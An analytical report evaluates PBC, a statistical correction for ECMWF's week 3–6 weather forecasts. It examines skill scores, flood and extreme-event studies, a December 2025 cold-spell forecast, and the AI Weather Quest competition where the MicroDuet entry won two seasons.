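The absolute gain grows quickly at first and then levels off, because old errors fade almost as fast as new ones appear. The percentage gain keeps rising because the uncorrected skill is close to zero at the longest ranges. One could truthfully say that the correction multiplied skill by five at days 40–46, even though the corrected forecast would have less than half the skill of the one for days 19–25.

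Chance errors in the estimated bias remove a larger share of the gain at short range. With 100 independent past weeks, they lower skill by about (1 − s)/100. The loss is 0.003 for days 5–11, more than a third of the gain, and 0.009 for days 40–46, about a sixth of the gain.

The table overstates what PBC could add to forecasts that already have ECMWF's routine correction. For those forecasts, PBC would depend more on its regression, which can give an overconfident model less weight. In the first week, the ensemble's departures from climatology are usually justified, so the best weight should be near 1 and there is little to gain. By week 6, a model that still makes confident forecasts could lose many points, which a smaller weight would recover. If the forecast has no signal, though, a smaller weight can only raise its score to zero, the same as climatology.

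Some signal may survive in weeks 5 and 6. Cohen told Winn, as quoted by Sinclair, that longer forecasts can draw on "slow, varying boundary forces" such as El Niño. But PBC's information about past weather would be fairly old by then. For a forecast of days 40–46, the two past weeks in the regression began 46 and 85 days before the target week.

The warming trend doesn't weaken at longer ranges, so it probably accounts for a growing share of the temperature skill as the model's own signal fades. A trend-only baseline would therefore be even more important for testing PBC in weeks 5 and 6 than in weeks 3 and 4.

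## Extreme weather, floods and one forecast cold spell

PBC also improves forecasts of rare events, such as a week hotter than 95% of past weeks at the same place and time of year. In week 3, its skill was 51% higher than debiased ECMWF's for extreme heat and 39% higher for extreme high pressure. PBC scored higher than raw ECMWF in a study of more than 2,400 floods, but those scores are hard to interpret because the study covers only weeks in which a flood occurred.

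### The Brier skill score

In the revised manuscript, Guan and colleagues count a week as extreme if its value is above the 95th percentile or below the 5th for that place and time of year, so each kind of extreme occurs about 5% of the time over the long run. The April version used the highest and lowest quintiles, which each cover about ten weeks a year and include a lot of ordinary weather.

The Brier score (BS) of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability P and the outcome O, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

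BS = (P − O)²

The Brier skill score (BSS) compares the forecast with climatology, which gives these events a probability of 5% every week:

BSS = 1 − (sum of the forecast's BS) ÷ (sum of climatology's BS)

The scale is the same as for RPSS. The RPS is the sum of four Brier scores, one for each quintile limit, so the two skill scores behave similarly.

Suppose a forecast gives extreme heat a 16.5% chance in one week out of five and about a 2% chance in the other four, and these probabilities are right. Its BSS is 0.07. A planner who prepared only in the high-risk weeks would be ready for two thirds of the extreme weeks, although five out of six preparations would be unnecessary. If one week in five were still high-risk, a BSS of 0.11 would require probabilities of about 19% and 1.5%. The planner would then be ready for about three quarters of the extreme weeks, with the same number of preparations.

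### Extreme weather over nine years

For 2016–2024, debiased ECMWF had a week 3 BSS of 0.07 for extreme heat and 0.05 for extreme high pressure. PBC raised these to about 0.11 and 0.07, absolute gains of about 0.035 and 0.02. These gains are similar to or slightly larger than PBC's gains in RPSS, so PBC did not improve ordinary forecasts at the expense of forecasts of these extremes. Guan and colleagues also report that PBC had positive skill for extreme precipitation and for all the extreme lows, which include unusually cold weeks.

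In week 4, PBC improved forecasts of extremes in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature. The April version, which used quintile events, had gains in 87–97% of cells at both lead times. Its percentage gains over debiased ECMWF were larger in week 4 than in week 3, at 44–54% versus 31–35% for temperature and 35–95% versus 15–41% for pressure. Lower baseline scores in week 4 would explain at least part of the difference.

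The warming trend also affects these results. In the earlier tropical example, a typical week is 0.3 standard deviations warmer than the baseline average. Extreme heat then occurs in about 9% of weeks instead of 5%, and forecasting 9% every week would give a BSS of about 0.02. Extreme cold occurs in only 2.6% of weeks, and forecasting 2.6% every week would also give a BSS of about 0.02. A positive score for extreme cold can therefore come partly from forecasting a lower probability every week, which doesn't help identify which weeks will be cold.

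Extremely dry weeks have the same problem as the lowest precipitation quintile. Where more than 5% of past weeks had no rain, no week can count as extremely dry. If this were true of a third of the scored cells, a forecast that gave the event zero probability in those cells and repeated climatology elsewhere would score about 0.03.

PBC also has fewer examples of rare events to learn from. The 80 to 200 separate weeks that Debias++ uses to estimate a bias contain only about 4 to 10 extreme weeks.

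### The flood study

The floods come from the catalogue of the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, a service of the United Nations and the European Commission. For each flood, Guan and colleagues drew a box extending 10° in every direction from the flood's centre. They scored forecasts of heavy precipitation in that box for the week beginning on the flood's start date. The revised study covers 2016 to May 2026 and includes 2,435 floods for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4.

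Raw ECMWF scored 0.04–0.06, and PBC scored 76–92% higher. If the larger percentage belongs to the lower starting score, PBC scored about 0.08 and 0.11. For the 88 severe floods, PBC's gains were 86–150%. That is too few cases for precise percentages, but PBC's advantage shows no sign of disappearing in the worst floods.

These scores measure forecasts of rain over a large region, not forecasts of floods. Near the equator, a 20° box is about 2,200 km on each side and covers about one and a half times the area of India. A forecast can therefore score well by predicting heavy rain far from the flooded river. Rain that fell before the start date does not count, even if it caused the flood. The number of independent cases is well below 2,400, because one monsoon or storm system can cause several floods whose boxes overlap.

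### Scoring only the weeks with floods

More seriously, the study leaves out all the weeks when no flood occurred. Someone who predicts heavy rain every week will look good in such a test, because it leaves out most of the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, which Lerch and colleagues analysed in 2017.

This table shows the BSS of someone who gives the same probability of extreme precipitation every week and everywhere. It assumes that such precipitation occurs in 5% of cells over all weeks and in 15% of the cells in the flood boxes. (The 15% is invented.)

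| Constant forecast | BSS over all weeks | BSS in flood weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (climatology) | 0 | 0 |
| 7% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 15% | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The constant forecast of 10% contains no information about the coming weather, yet it scores about as well in flood weeks as raw ECMWF did, so raw ECMWF's positive flood scores are not good evidence that it can predict floods three or four weeks ahead. PBC's scores of about 0.08 and 0.11 are higher than any constant forecast could reach in this example, but a constant forecast could reach them if extreme precipitation covered more than 15% of the boxes.

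The results for all dates largely answer this objection, because they include the false alarms and PBC still had positive skill for extreme precipitation. Forecasting 10% every week would have lowered its skill by about 0.05. Both of PBC's corrections also work against this by pulling average probabilities toward the observed frequencies.

A small excess in the forecast probability could still matter. Forecasting 7% instead of 5% lowers skill by less than 0.01 over all weeks but raises it by almost 0.03 in flood weeks, which is more than half of PBC's gain over raw ECMWF. The excess would also be hard to see in a global average if it occurred only in the regions and seasons where floods are common.

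A fairer flood study would also score the same boxes on the same calendar dates in years without a flood. If PBC still beat raw ECMWF across flood and non-flood years combined, its advantage could not come from forecasting heavy rain too often.

### Why routine debiasing lowers the flood score

Debiased ECMWF scored lower on floods than raw ECMWF. Guan and colleagues report this without explaining it, but there are two likely reasons.

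Debiasing counts ensemble members above the model's 95th percentile, but the observed 95th percentile defines the event, and it is a noisy estimate. Five overlapping weeks from each of 20 years contain only about 40 separate weeks, of which about two should be above the 95th percentile. If a place happened to have few very wet weeks in those years, its observed limit will be too low.

Suppose the observed limit at such a place is 100 mm, and the true chance of exceeding it is 8%. ECMWF's model simulates rainfall realistically there, and the 95th percentile of its much larger set of hindcasts is 115 mm. In an ordinary week, about 8% of the ensemble members exceed 100 mm and 5% exceed 115 mm. Raw ECMWF therefore gives the right probability, while debiased ECMWF gives about 5%, which is too low. When each limit is estimated from 40 separate weeks, the loss from ignoring these differences is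 about 1/40, or 0.025. Correcting the model's bias gains much more than this for temperature and pressure, but for precipitation the loss may be larger than the benefit.

The other reason is that the sample contains only weeks with floods. If the model produces heavy rain too often in some region, debiasing lowers the forecast probability of heavy rain, which is correct on average but lowers the score in these weeks. Scores over all dates can separate the two effects, because only the mismatch between the limits should lower them. Debiased ECMWF did have a lower RPSS for precipitation than raw ECMWF over all dates, although dry places may also have contributed.

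ECMWF's routine bias correction made flood forecasts worse, but in the April version it raised week-4 skill for temperature and pressure extremes from negative to positive. Judah Cohen's statement to Gizmodo, quoted by MIT News, that "previous bias correction schemes actually made forecasts of extreme weather worse" is therefore too broad.

### What changed after the April version

The April version scored forecasts of the wettest quintile for 543 floods from 2022 to 2024, all of which began on a Monday or a Friday. In week 4, both raw and debiased ECMWF usually scored below climatology, while PBC scored above it in each of the three years. The revision includes more than four times as many floods, covers more than ten years and scores forecasts of a rarer event.

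Raw ECMWF's change from negative to positive skill does not mean that its forecasts improved, because forecasting heavy rain every week scores higher when the event is rarer. If flood weeks add ten percentage points to the event's frequency, the best constant forecast scores about 0.05 for the wettest quintile and 0.07 for the wettest 5%.

How the scores are averaged may matter even more. In April, Guan and colleagues calculated a score for each flood and then averaged the scores. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain in the wettest quintile throughout two boxes, and such rain falls on 40% of the first box and 5% of the second. The two scores are 0.11 and −0.57, which average −0.23. Pooling the errors before calculating the score, as the revision does for its global results, gives −0.03. A few boxes with little such rain can therefore pull an average of separate scores far below zero.

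PBC scored higher than raw ECMWF in both versions, so its advantage does not depend on one choice of event or years, but the size of that advantage is much less certain.

### The cold spell of December 2025

On 20 November 2025, the researchers submitted a week 4 forecast for 15–21 December from MicroDuet, their competition entry based on PBC. Guan and colleagues write that the forecast anticipated a cold air outbreak in the eastern United States, which they call an "extreme cold event", and that debiased ECMWF missed it.

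The week was colder than normal in much of the region. The US Department of Agriculture's *Weekly Weather and Crop Bulletin* (2025) gives average temperatures for 14–20 December, one day earlier than the forecast week. The table compares them with the 1991–2020 normal.

| City | Difference from normal |
|---|---|
| Cleveland | −3.9 °C |
| Washington | −3.3 °C |
| Newark | −2.8 °C |
| Philadelphia | −2.2 °C |
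| Boston | −1.1 °C |
| Atlanta | −0.6 °C |
| Burlington, Vermont | +1.1 °C |
| Miami | +1.7 °C |

If weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the coldest fifth of weeks are at least 2.5 °C below average and the coldest 5% are at least 4.9 °C below. By that estimate, Cleveland, Washington and Newark had a week in the coldest fifth, but none had an extreme week by the manuscript's definition. USDA reports temperatures as much as 5.6 °C below normal farther west, in the eastern Corn Belt, so parts of that area may have had an extreme week.

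Single days were more severe than the weekly averages. Bluefield, West Virginia, fell to −18 °C on 15 December, a record low for that date. On the same day, Washington had its coldest December day since 2022, according to the weather blog Wide World of Weather (2025). But by 19 December, Burlington and Providence were setting records for warmth.

Much of the cold also came before the forecast week. The Midwestern Regional Climate Center's *December 2025 Overview* reports that the Midwest was 4–9 °C below normal for 1–15 December. Its weekly summary, *December 8-14, 2025*, shows northeastern Ohio at least 5.6 °C below normal in the week before the one MicroDuet forecast. The National Weather Service ranked the first 16 days of the month among the ten coldest such periods on record at three stations in and around the Ohio Valley, and temperatures then gradually recovered. MicroDuet's week 4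 forecasts for 1–7 and 8–14 December would therefore be at least as interesting as the one in the manuscript.

The cold was hard to predict even at much shorter range. Burg (2025), in *Models Missed Signals for a Cold December*, found that on 2 December the main US and European models, including ECMWF's AI model, still forecast a warm East for around 15 December. By 8 December they all forecast cold. Burg works for WindBorne, a forecasting company, and says its own model did better.

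Other AI systems also forecast cold. On 1 December, Climate Impact Company's consultancy note *U.S. Week 2-4 Forecasts Stay Cold North Although Less Intense* (2025) reported that all the AI forecasts the company followed showed a cold week 3 across most of the eastern half of the country, much colder than in the operational models. MicroDuet's forecast was issued 11 days earlier, which counts in its favor.

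Researchers can easily find a success like this by looking back through many forecasts. Someone with no skill who favored cold in half of all weeks would correctly anticipate a week in the coldest fifth about five times a year in any one region. The December forecast is somewhat better evidence because, as MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* reported in January 2026, it received wide media coverage before the cold arrived. But the researchers decided to include it in their manuscript after the event, and they chose a case that debiased ECMWF had missed.

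Leaving aside how this case was selected, if MicroDuet gave the coldest fifth a probability of 30%, that outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under its forecast as under climatology. Raising that ratio above 20 would take eight independent successes of the same kind, with no failures.

The case also can't show where the cold signal came from. MIT News wrote that the winning model used Arctic indicators Cohen has studied for decades, such as October snow cover in Siberia. It said a correct forecast would show the value of combining these indicators with AI. But Guan and colleagues list no such indicators among PBC's inputs. Both parts of MicroDuet correct ECMWF's ensemble, so any influence of Siberian snow could have reached the forecast only through ECMWF's own model.

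Cohen told Winn that PBC improves predictions of extremes, "whether it's flooding or cold spells or something else". For cold spells, the positive score over nine years is much better evidence than the December forecast, even though it is unclear how much warming contributed to that score. A direct test would take every week in which PBC gave extreme cold a raised probability, say 15%, and count how often extreme cold followed, so that false alarms were included as well as successes. Anyone could run this test on the existing forecasts for 2016–2024.

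## How the AI Weather Quest collects and scores entries

MicroDuet's forecast for the cold week of December 2025 was an entry in the AI Weather Quest, the real-time competition that ECMWF opened in August 2025. Every week, teams submit probabilities for weeks 3 and 4, and ECMWF scores them against climatology after the weather has happened. The World Meteorological Organization endorses the competition, and the European Union funds it. Talib and colleagues counted 28 teams at the start. By July 2026 there were more than 55, according to ECMWF's *What's next?* (2026). Entry is free, and ECMWF gives no prize money.

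### From submission to score

Each forecast starts from conditions at midnight UTC on a Thursday, which counts as day 1. Under the timetable in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, the cold-spell forecast had these dates:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday 20 November 2025 | Cut-off for data |
| 4 | Sunday 23 November | Submissions close |
| 19–25 | 8–14 December | Week 3 |
| 26–32 | 15–21 December | Week 4 |
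| 37 | Friday 26 December | ECMWF publishes the scores |

Teams have four days to submit because some data arrive late. Dynamical subseasonal forecasts, for example, become available after a two-day delay, so a team correcting Thursday's ensemble may not get it until Saturday.

A full entry in the first year covered temperature, pressure and precipitation in both weeks. For each of these six forecasts, a model gives five quintile probabilities at every point on a global 1.5-degree grid, which comes to about 870,000 numbers across all six. Teams can also enter only some variables or only one week. ECMWF's software checks the date, the grid, and whether the probabilities at each point add up to between 0.8 and 1.2.

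These checks can't show which data a team used, so ECMWF relies on teams to respect the Thursday cut-off. A team that started from Sunday's conditions would have a lead time three days shorter than everyone else's. Debiased ECMWF's temperature score falls by about 0.03 between weeks 3 and 4, so the shorter lead time might add about 0.01 to a team's score.

Late entries depend on the same trust, because a team that submits a few days late could have used newer data, even though its forecast still arrives well before the first scored week. In January 2026, teams that had missed a deadline for technical reasons could still email their forecasts, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026).

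### Teams, models and data

ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) allows a team to have up to ten members and enter up to three models. Each person can belong to only one team, although a team can have unlisted helpers.

Teams can use any observations or forecasts, including ECMWF's. ECMWF explicitly welcomes models that correct dynamical forecasts, so MicroDuet's use of ECMWF's ensemble is within the rules. ECMWF can disqualify a team that resubmits somebody else's forecast "without significant transformation".

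ECMWF supplies training data only up to four months before each deadline. Teams must find more recent observations themselves, and PBC needs them because its regression uses the latest complete week.

The competition runs in 13-week periods, which ECMWF names after the season being forecast. The first forecasts for autumn 2025 started on 14 August and the last on 6 November. Together, the week 3 windows covered 1 September to 30 November, and the week 4 windows covered 8 September to 7 December. The cold-spell forecast therefore belongs to the winter period and did not count towards the autumn result in the PBC manuscript.

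To qualify for a period's ranking, a team must submit forecasts under the same model name every week. ECMWF asks teams to make only minimal changes during a period but lets them improve their models between periods, so scores under one name in two periods may come from different versions of a model. Before the competition opened, its advisers asked what "same model" should mean in practice (ECMWF, *Advisory Board Meeting #4 Summary of Results*, 2025). In April 2026, advisers noted that it was hard to link changes in performance to model updates (ECMWF, *Advisory Board Meeting #7 Summary of results*, 2026).

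Many models do not qualify for the full ranking, which requires forecasts for every variable in every week. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 teams entered 60 models in the autumn, and only 13 of the models qualified. In the winter, 18 of 66 qualified. Talib and colleagues report 39 qualifying models over the two seasons, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. Even by that figure, nearly half of the 74 models that took part had no complete season. The 34 teams whose systems MicroDuet outperformed, according to Guan and colleagues, include some that did not compete for the whole period.

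### Which places count

ECMWF compares the entries with ERA5T, the near-real-time version of ERA5. It calculates weekly temperature and pressure from six-hourly values, and precipitation from hourly totals. The quintile limits come from the same 100 past values per grid cell that the researchers used in their own tests.

The contest weights each cell by its area, as the researchers' tests did. The pressure score covers the whole globe, with half of its weight between 30°N and 30°S. The temperature and precipitation scores cover only cells with at least 50% land. Antarctica has about 9% of the world's land, so it considerably affects the temperature score, although almost nobody needs a forecast there.

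For precipitation, ECMWF also excludes places so dry that even the wettest quintile has 0 mm, according to its *Evaluation System*. Other dry places are still scored, so an entry can gain points by giving zero probability to categories that can't occur there, as in the researchers' tests on past forecasts.

The choice of ERA5T also matters most for precipitation. ERA5 takes its rainfall mainly from short forecasts by ECMWF's model, not from rain gauges. A method that trains on ERA5 may gain points by learning where that model produces too much or too little rain. ECMWF also compares entries with other rainfall records, including the satellite-based IMERG, but these comparisons don't affect the rankings. If a method kept its advantage when scored against IMERG, that would be better evidence of skill in forecasting real rain.

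### Weekly and period leaderboards

ECMWF publishes two kinds of leaderboard, one ranking the forecasts for a single week and the other ranking models on all the weeks of the period so far. Both use RPSS and have separate tables for week 3 and week 4. Visitors can choose temperature, pressure or precipitation, or the equally weighted average of all three. A model that scores 0.12, 0.10 and −0.10 averages 0.04 and ranks below one that scores 0.05 on all three.

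For the period score, ECMWF does not average the weekly scores. It adds up the forecast's errors over all places and weeks, does the same for climatology, and then divides the first total by the second. This example has two weeks:

| Week | Forecast's error | Climatology's error | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Both | 1.36 | 1.60 | 0.15 |

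The two weekly scores average only 0.10. The period score is higher because the first week, when the forecast did well, has more weight. Each week is weighted by climatology's error, which is largest when the weather is unusual. In any one cell, a week in the warmest or coldest quintile has three times the weight of a week in the middle quintile.

One line in *Evaluation System* describes period scores as based on "mean skill scores", but its formula divides total errors. The official code, which ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation* documents, does the same. The two methods should usually give similar results, because unusual weather in some regions coincides with ordinary weather in others, so climatology's global error changes much less than in the example.

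### Ranking a team by its best model

A team's rank depends only on its best model. In an example from ECMWF's guide to the leaderboards, the team CMAandFDU has the top two models and MicroEnsemble has the third, so MicroEnsemble ranks second among teams.

This rule rewards teams that enter three models. Suppose a team's three models are equally good, and chance moves each one's season score up or down by about 0.01, independently of the others. The best of the three scores will then be about 0.008 above the models' true skill on average. Models from one team usually share data and methods, so chance tends to affect their scores similarly. If the chance variations have a correlation of 0.9, the advantage shrinks to less than 0.003.

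The effect on rank can be larger. If ten teams are equally skilful and one enters three independent models while the others enter one each, that team has a 25% chance of winning instead of 10%. When every team enters three, the advantage largely cancels out between teams, but they all keep it over the dynamical benchmarks, which have one entry each.

The rule also lets a team lead different tables with different models. In the PBC manuscript, Guan and colleagues report that one model, MicroDuet, ranked first for every variable and lead time. Choosing the best of three models could still have raised its score a little.

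### The dynamical benchmarks

The leaderboards also include unranked forecasts from national and international weather centres. Forecasts from six of these centres make up a combined benchmark, the multi-model mean. ECMWF lists each model's set-up on a page that it still marks as in development. Where a centre runs few ensemble members, ECMWF adds runs from the previous one or two days.

| Centre | Ensemble members | Hindcast years | Hindcast values | Loss from sampling noise |
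|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 101 | Latest 20 | 440 | 0.010 |
| Canada | 21 | 2001–2020 | 160 | 0.048 |
| United States | 32 | 1999–2010 | 240 | 0.031 |
| South Korea | 24 | 1993–2016 | 336 | 0.042 |
| Japan | 15 | 1991–2020 | 300 | 0.067 |
| Russia | 41 | 1991–2020 | 330 | 0.024 |

The last column gives the RPSS that an ensemble of that size would lose in a week when nothing is predictable. For several centres, this loss is as large as the skill of a good subseasonal forecast. Combining the six centres' models with equal weight reduces the loss to about 0.006, which is less than ECMWF's ensemble loses alone. China's four-member model, which is on ECMWF's list but not in the combination, would lose 0.25.

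All six benchmarks receive the routine correction, which uses quintile limits calculated from each model's own hindcasts. This makes new temperature forecasts from the US, South Korean, Japanese and Russian models look too warm, because their hindcasts cover earlier, cooler years. Those years are on average nine or ten years earlier than the 2005–2024 period used to set the observed limits for a 2025 forecast.

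In the earlier tropical example, a forecast with the right amount of warming scores about 0.05. If a model's limits are ten years too old, its forecast counts the warming twice, and the score falls to almost zero. This makes these four models easier to beat on temperature than it sounds, and the problem also affects the six-centre mean.

ECMWF's benchmark avoids this problem because its hindcasts cover the latest 20 years. It calculates its limits from 440 values, compared with 1,980 in the researchers' own tests. Using fewer values adds noise, but this should lower its score by only about 0.002. It is the most informative benchmark for MicroDuet because MicroDuet corrects the same ensemble.

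ECMWF also enters its own AI models in the competition, including a 200-member version of AIFS-SUBS entered by Schloer and colleagues. The organisers have ties to the winning team too. Two co-authors of the PBC paper are from ECMWF, and another, Jonathan Weyn of Microsoft, was on the competition's advisory board in January 2026. But outsiders can check the results, because ECMWF publishes the scoring code and every submitted forecast. According to its data timetable, it released the autumn 2025 forecasts on 15 December 2025 and those for the last period of the first year on 14 September 2026.

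### Hindsight and luck

Real-time scoring removes the doubts about hindsight left by the tests on past forecasts, because MicroDuet's designers could not have chosen its windows, inputs or weights to fit the autumn of 2025. They also could not leave out inconvenient weeks, since a model that misses a week drops out of the period ranking.

Luck can affect the results even when forecasts are scored in real time. A model that is only as good as its rival will beat it in at least ten of 13 independent weeks about 5% of the time. The actual chance is higher because successive weeks are not fully independent.

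A small lead takes more weeks of scores to become convincing than a large one. Suppose the difference between two models' scores typically varies by 0.03 from week to week. The average difference over a season of 13 independent weeks has a standard error of about 0.008, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be luck. Over four seasons, the standard error falls to about 0.004, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

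The winner's score is also likely to be somewhat above its true skill, because the winner of a close contest has usually been lucky. If ten models have equal skill and chance moves each score independently by about 0.01, the highest score will on average be about 0.015 above their true skill.

Sudden stratospheric warmings over the Arctic happen mainly in winter, so an autumn win is little evidence of how well a model handles them. Advisers suggested scoring models separately by weather pattern and by how predictable the conditions were. ECMWF agreed this would be useful but thought the samples might be too small for public leaderboards.

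### Rules for the second year

The second year began on 13 August 2026. Entrants still forecast temperature, pressure and precipitation, and ECMWF is adding scores for each continent to the public leaderboards. Until now, the leaderboards have used only global scores, although ECMWF published regional scores in spreadsheets. Each model now has a label for its type, such as data-driven or post-processing. ECMWF also releases forecasts on day 5, as soon as submissions close, so outsiders can study them before the weather happens.

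The first of two new forecast variables is tropical storm days, which teams forecast for whole ocean basins. A week with one storm on three days and two storms on two other days has seven storm days. Teams give probabilities for three categories, each covering about a third of past weeks. ECMWF scores each basin only in its active season, which is June to November for the North Atlantic and north-west Pacific, and December to February for two parts of the southern Indian Ocean.

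The second is the Madden–Julian Oscillation. Teams give a probability for each of its eight phases, which describe where its cloud and rain are, and for an inactive state. ECMWF uses a Brier skill score to evaluate the forecasts for the Thursday of each target week.

Teams could practise both during the autumn, and both count for forecasts that started on or after 12 November 2026. ECMWF is due to publish the first scores on 18 December.

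These scores will be much noisier than the global ones, because a 13-week season has only 13 outcomes for the Madden–Julian Oscillation at each lead time, and 26 for storms in two basins. The averaging method will also matter more. *Evaluation System* describes a period score that pools errors, while *Forecast Evaluation* describes an average of separate skill scores. The two could rank models differently because climatology's error depends on the outcome. For example, if the inactive state normally has a probability of 40% and each active phase 7.5%, climatology's error is more than twice as large when a phase occurs as when the oscillation is inactive.

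PBC could correct storm-day forecasts much as it corrects rainfall forecasts, because the three categories run from low to high. The phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation form a cycle with no lowest or highest phase, so PBC would need a different way to make its corrected probabilities consistent.

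## How the winning entry performed in the competition

MicroDuet, the entry built on PBC, finished first in the first two seasons of the AI Weather Quest, autumn (September to November 2025) and winter (December 2025 to February 2026). Its strongest result was in autumn, when it led for all three variables in both week 3 and week 4. Its team was not among the top scorers in March to May 2026, and says a problem with its input data made its forecasts worse that season.

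### What MicroDuet was

Jonathan Weyn of Microsoft leads MicroEnsemble, the ten-member team behind MicroDuet. Its members come from Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the University of Toronto, a Brazilian mathematics institute and the company Rhiza Research. The team's page on ECMWF's competition website, titled *MicroEnsemble*, lists three models. Huracan is PoET, the neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble. StillLearning is PBC applied directly to that ensemble. MicroDuet combines the two approaches.

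Guan and colleagues considered three options for each variable and lead time: PBC applied to ECMWF's ensemble (PBC-ECMWF), PBC applied to PoET's output (PBC-PoET), or an equal average of both. They chose whichever had the highest RPSS in 2024. The choice was the same for week 3 and week 4:

| Variable | Weight on PBC-ECMWF | Weight on PBC-PoET |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50% | 50% |
| Precipitation | 100% | 0% |
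| Pressure | 0% | 100% |

The precipitation result is therefore evidence for PBC alone, but the pressure result depends heavily on PoET. In the 2024 tests, PBC raised PoET's pressure score by 15–23%, so PoET alone accounted for more than four fifths of the final score. PBC raised PoET's temperature score by only 5–7%, though half of the temperature forecast doesn't use PoET.

PBC's contribution to MicroDuet's pressure forecasts is somewhat uncertain. The team's page describes MicroDuet as an ensemble of Huracan and StillLearning, and Huracan is PoET without PBC. If MicroDuet used Huracan's pressure forecasts unchanged, its first place for pressure would not be evidence for PBC. The manuscript's account is more specific and more likely to be right. Anyone can check this by looking at MicroDuet's pressure probabilities, because Huracan's are whole percentages, calculated by counting 100 ensemble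 members, while PBC's corrections would almost always produce fractions of a percent.

If the manuscript's description is right, the difference in pressure scores between the team's separate MicroDuet and Huracan entries also directly measures what PBC added in real time. Guan and colleagues do not include Huracan or StillLearning in their comparison of competition scores.

The team reports using fewer than four graphics processors for StillLearning and between 64 and 256 for Huracan. These figures are maximums for development or forecasting, not measurements of the computing needed to run each method, but they support the description of PBC as lightweight.

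### First place in autumn 2025

In autumn, MicroDuet had the highest score on all six combinations of variable and lead time. It beat the debiased dynamical models of six forecasting centres, the average of those six, three versions of ECMWF's AI model and the other teams' entries. CMAandFDU, a joint team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came second at both lead times for the score averaged over the three variables, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025).

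MicroDuet scored 0.06–0.07 for precipitation. Guan and colleagues report that this was twice the six-centre average's score in week 3 and three times its score in week 4, so the average scored about 0.03 in week 3 and 0.02 in week 4. Each of the six centres scored below climatology on its own.

The precipitation score agrees well with the test on past forecasts, in which PBC scored about 0.07 over nine years. If the researchers' knowledge of past weather had greatly inflated that result, the real-time score should have been much lower. One season can't rule out a small drop, but the agreement is the best available evidence that PBC's measured skill holds for new forecasts.

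The comparison with the six centres is less impressive than it sounds because their benchmarks use hindcast limits, which seem to harm precipitation forecasts, and several centres have small ensembles. Averaging the six models removes most of the sampling noise, which alone could turn slightly negative scores into positive ones. The six-centre average is therefore a fairer benchmark than any single centre except ECMWF, whose ensemble MicroDuet uses.

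### How many teams it beat

ECMWF counted 35 teams in autumn and 37 in winter. Both counts include MicroEnsemble, which is why the manuscript refers to 34 other teams in autumn. Five teams dropped out after autumn and seven new ones joined in winter, so 42 teams took part over the two seasons.

Far fewer had complete scores. Loegel and colleagues give 13 for autumn and 18 for winter and label these as models, but ECMWF's webinar slides label the same numbers as teams. The slides are almost certainly right. Thirteen models in one season and 18 in the next could include at most 31 different models, yet Talib and colleagues counted 39 that qualified in at least one season. With up to three models per team, 39 is easily possible. (The categories in their chart add up to 38, so one model is missing or miscounted.)

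MicroDuet ranked first on the average of the three variables, ahead of 12 other teams in autumn and 17 in winter. More teams may have competed on individual variables, because a team that forecast only temperature, for example, could still have a complete temperature score.

The strict entry rule helps explain the small numbers. ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026) records that similar competitions allow one missed submission per period. The organisers said they could not introduce this in the first year but might consider it for the second. Some capable teams may have dropped out of the autumn and winter rankings after a single technical failure.

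### A close win in winter

In winter, MicroDuet again came first in both weeks on the average of the three variables. The team LP was second in week 3 and third in week 4. ECMWF's AI team, AIFS, was third in week 3 and fourth in week 4. In its announcement of the results, ECMWF (2026) described the leaderboard as "close at the top", with MicroEnsemble "just above LP".

LP's only member is Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China. At ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026), Lu presented the scores of LP's model, LPM, alongside those of ECMWF's dynamical benchmark. The last row averages the other three.

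| Variable | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

Because MicroDuet finished ahead of LPM, its average score must have been above 0.067 in week 3 and above 0.035 in week 4. It therefore led ECMWF's benchmark by at least 0.023 in week 3 and 0.017 in week 4.

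These scores also help test MicroEnsemble's claim that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF. In week 4 of the winter season, both MicroDuet and LPM at least doubled it. In week 3, doubling it would have required a score of about 0.087, which is 0.02 higher than LPM's. MicroDuet's week 3 score was described as "just above" LPM's, so it was probably less than double that of debiased ECMWF.

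Guan and colleagues report that MicroDuet placed first for each variable in autumn. For winter, they make the narrower claim that it was the only model to beat the six-centre average for all three variables, so another model could have placed first for one of them.

Two wins in a row are better evidence of skill than one, but they don't rule out luck. Seven of the 18 fully scored teams beat climatology in winter. If those seven had been equally skilful, the autumn winner would still have had a one in seven chance of winning again. Comparing the entry with ECMWF's model week by week is more informative than the rankings.

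### What LP's simple method achieved

LPM uses the same ECMWF ensemble as MicroDuet but needs no training. It takes a weighted average of two sets of probabilities. One set uses quintile limits from ECMWF's hindcasts, as debiased ECMWF does. The other uses limits from ERA5, as raw ECMWF does. Before calculating this second set, Lu subtracts the average error over the previous four weeks from the temperature forecasts and the average error over the previous three weeks from the pressure forecasts, but does not correct precipitation.

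LPM's precipitation forecast is just a blend of raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts. It scored about 0.05 higher than debiased ECMWF in both weeks, while PBC scored about 0.07 higher than that baseline in the nine-year test. The periods differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but a simple blend may achieve most of PBC's improvement for precipitation. Lu told ECMWF that the precipitation method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

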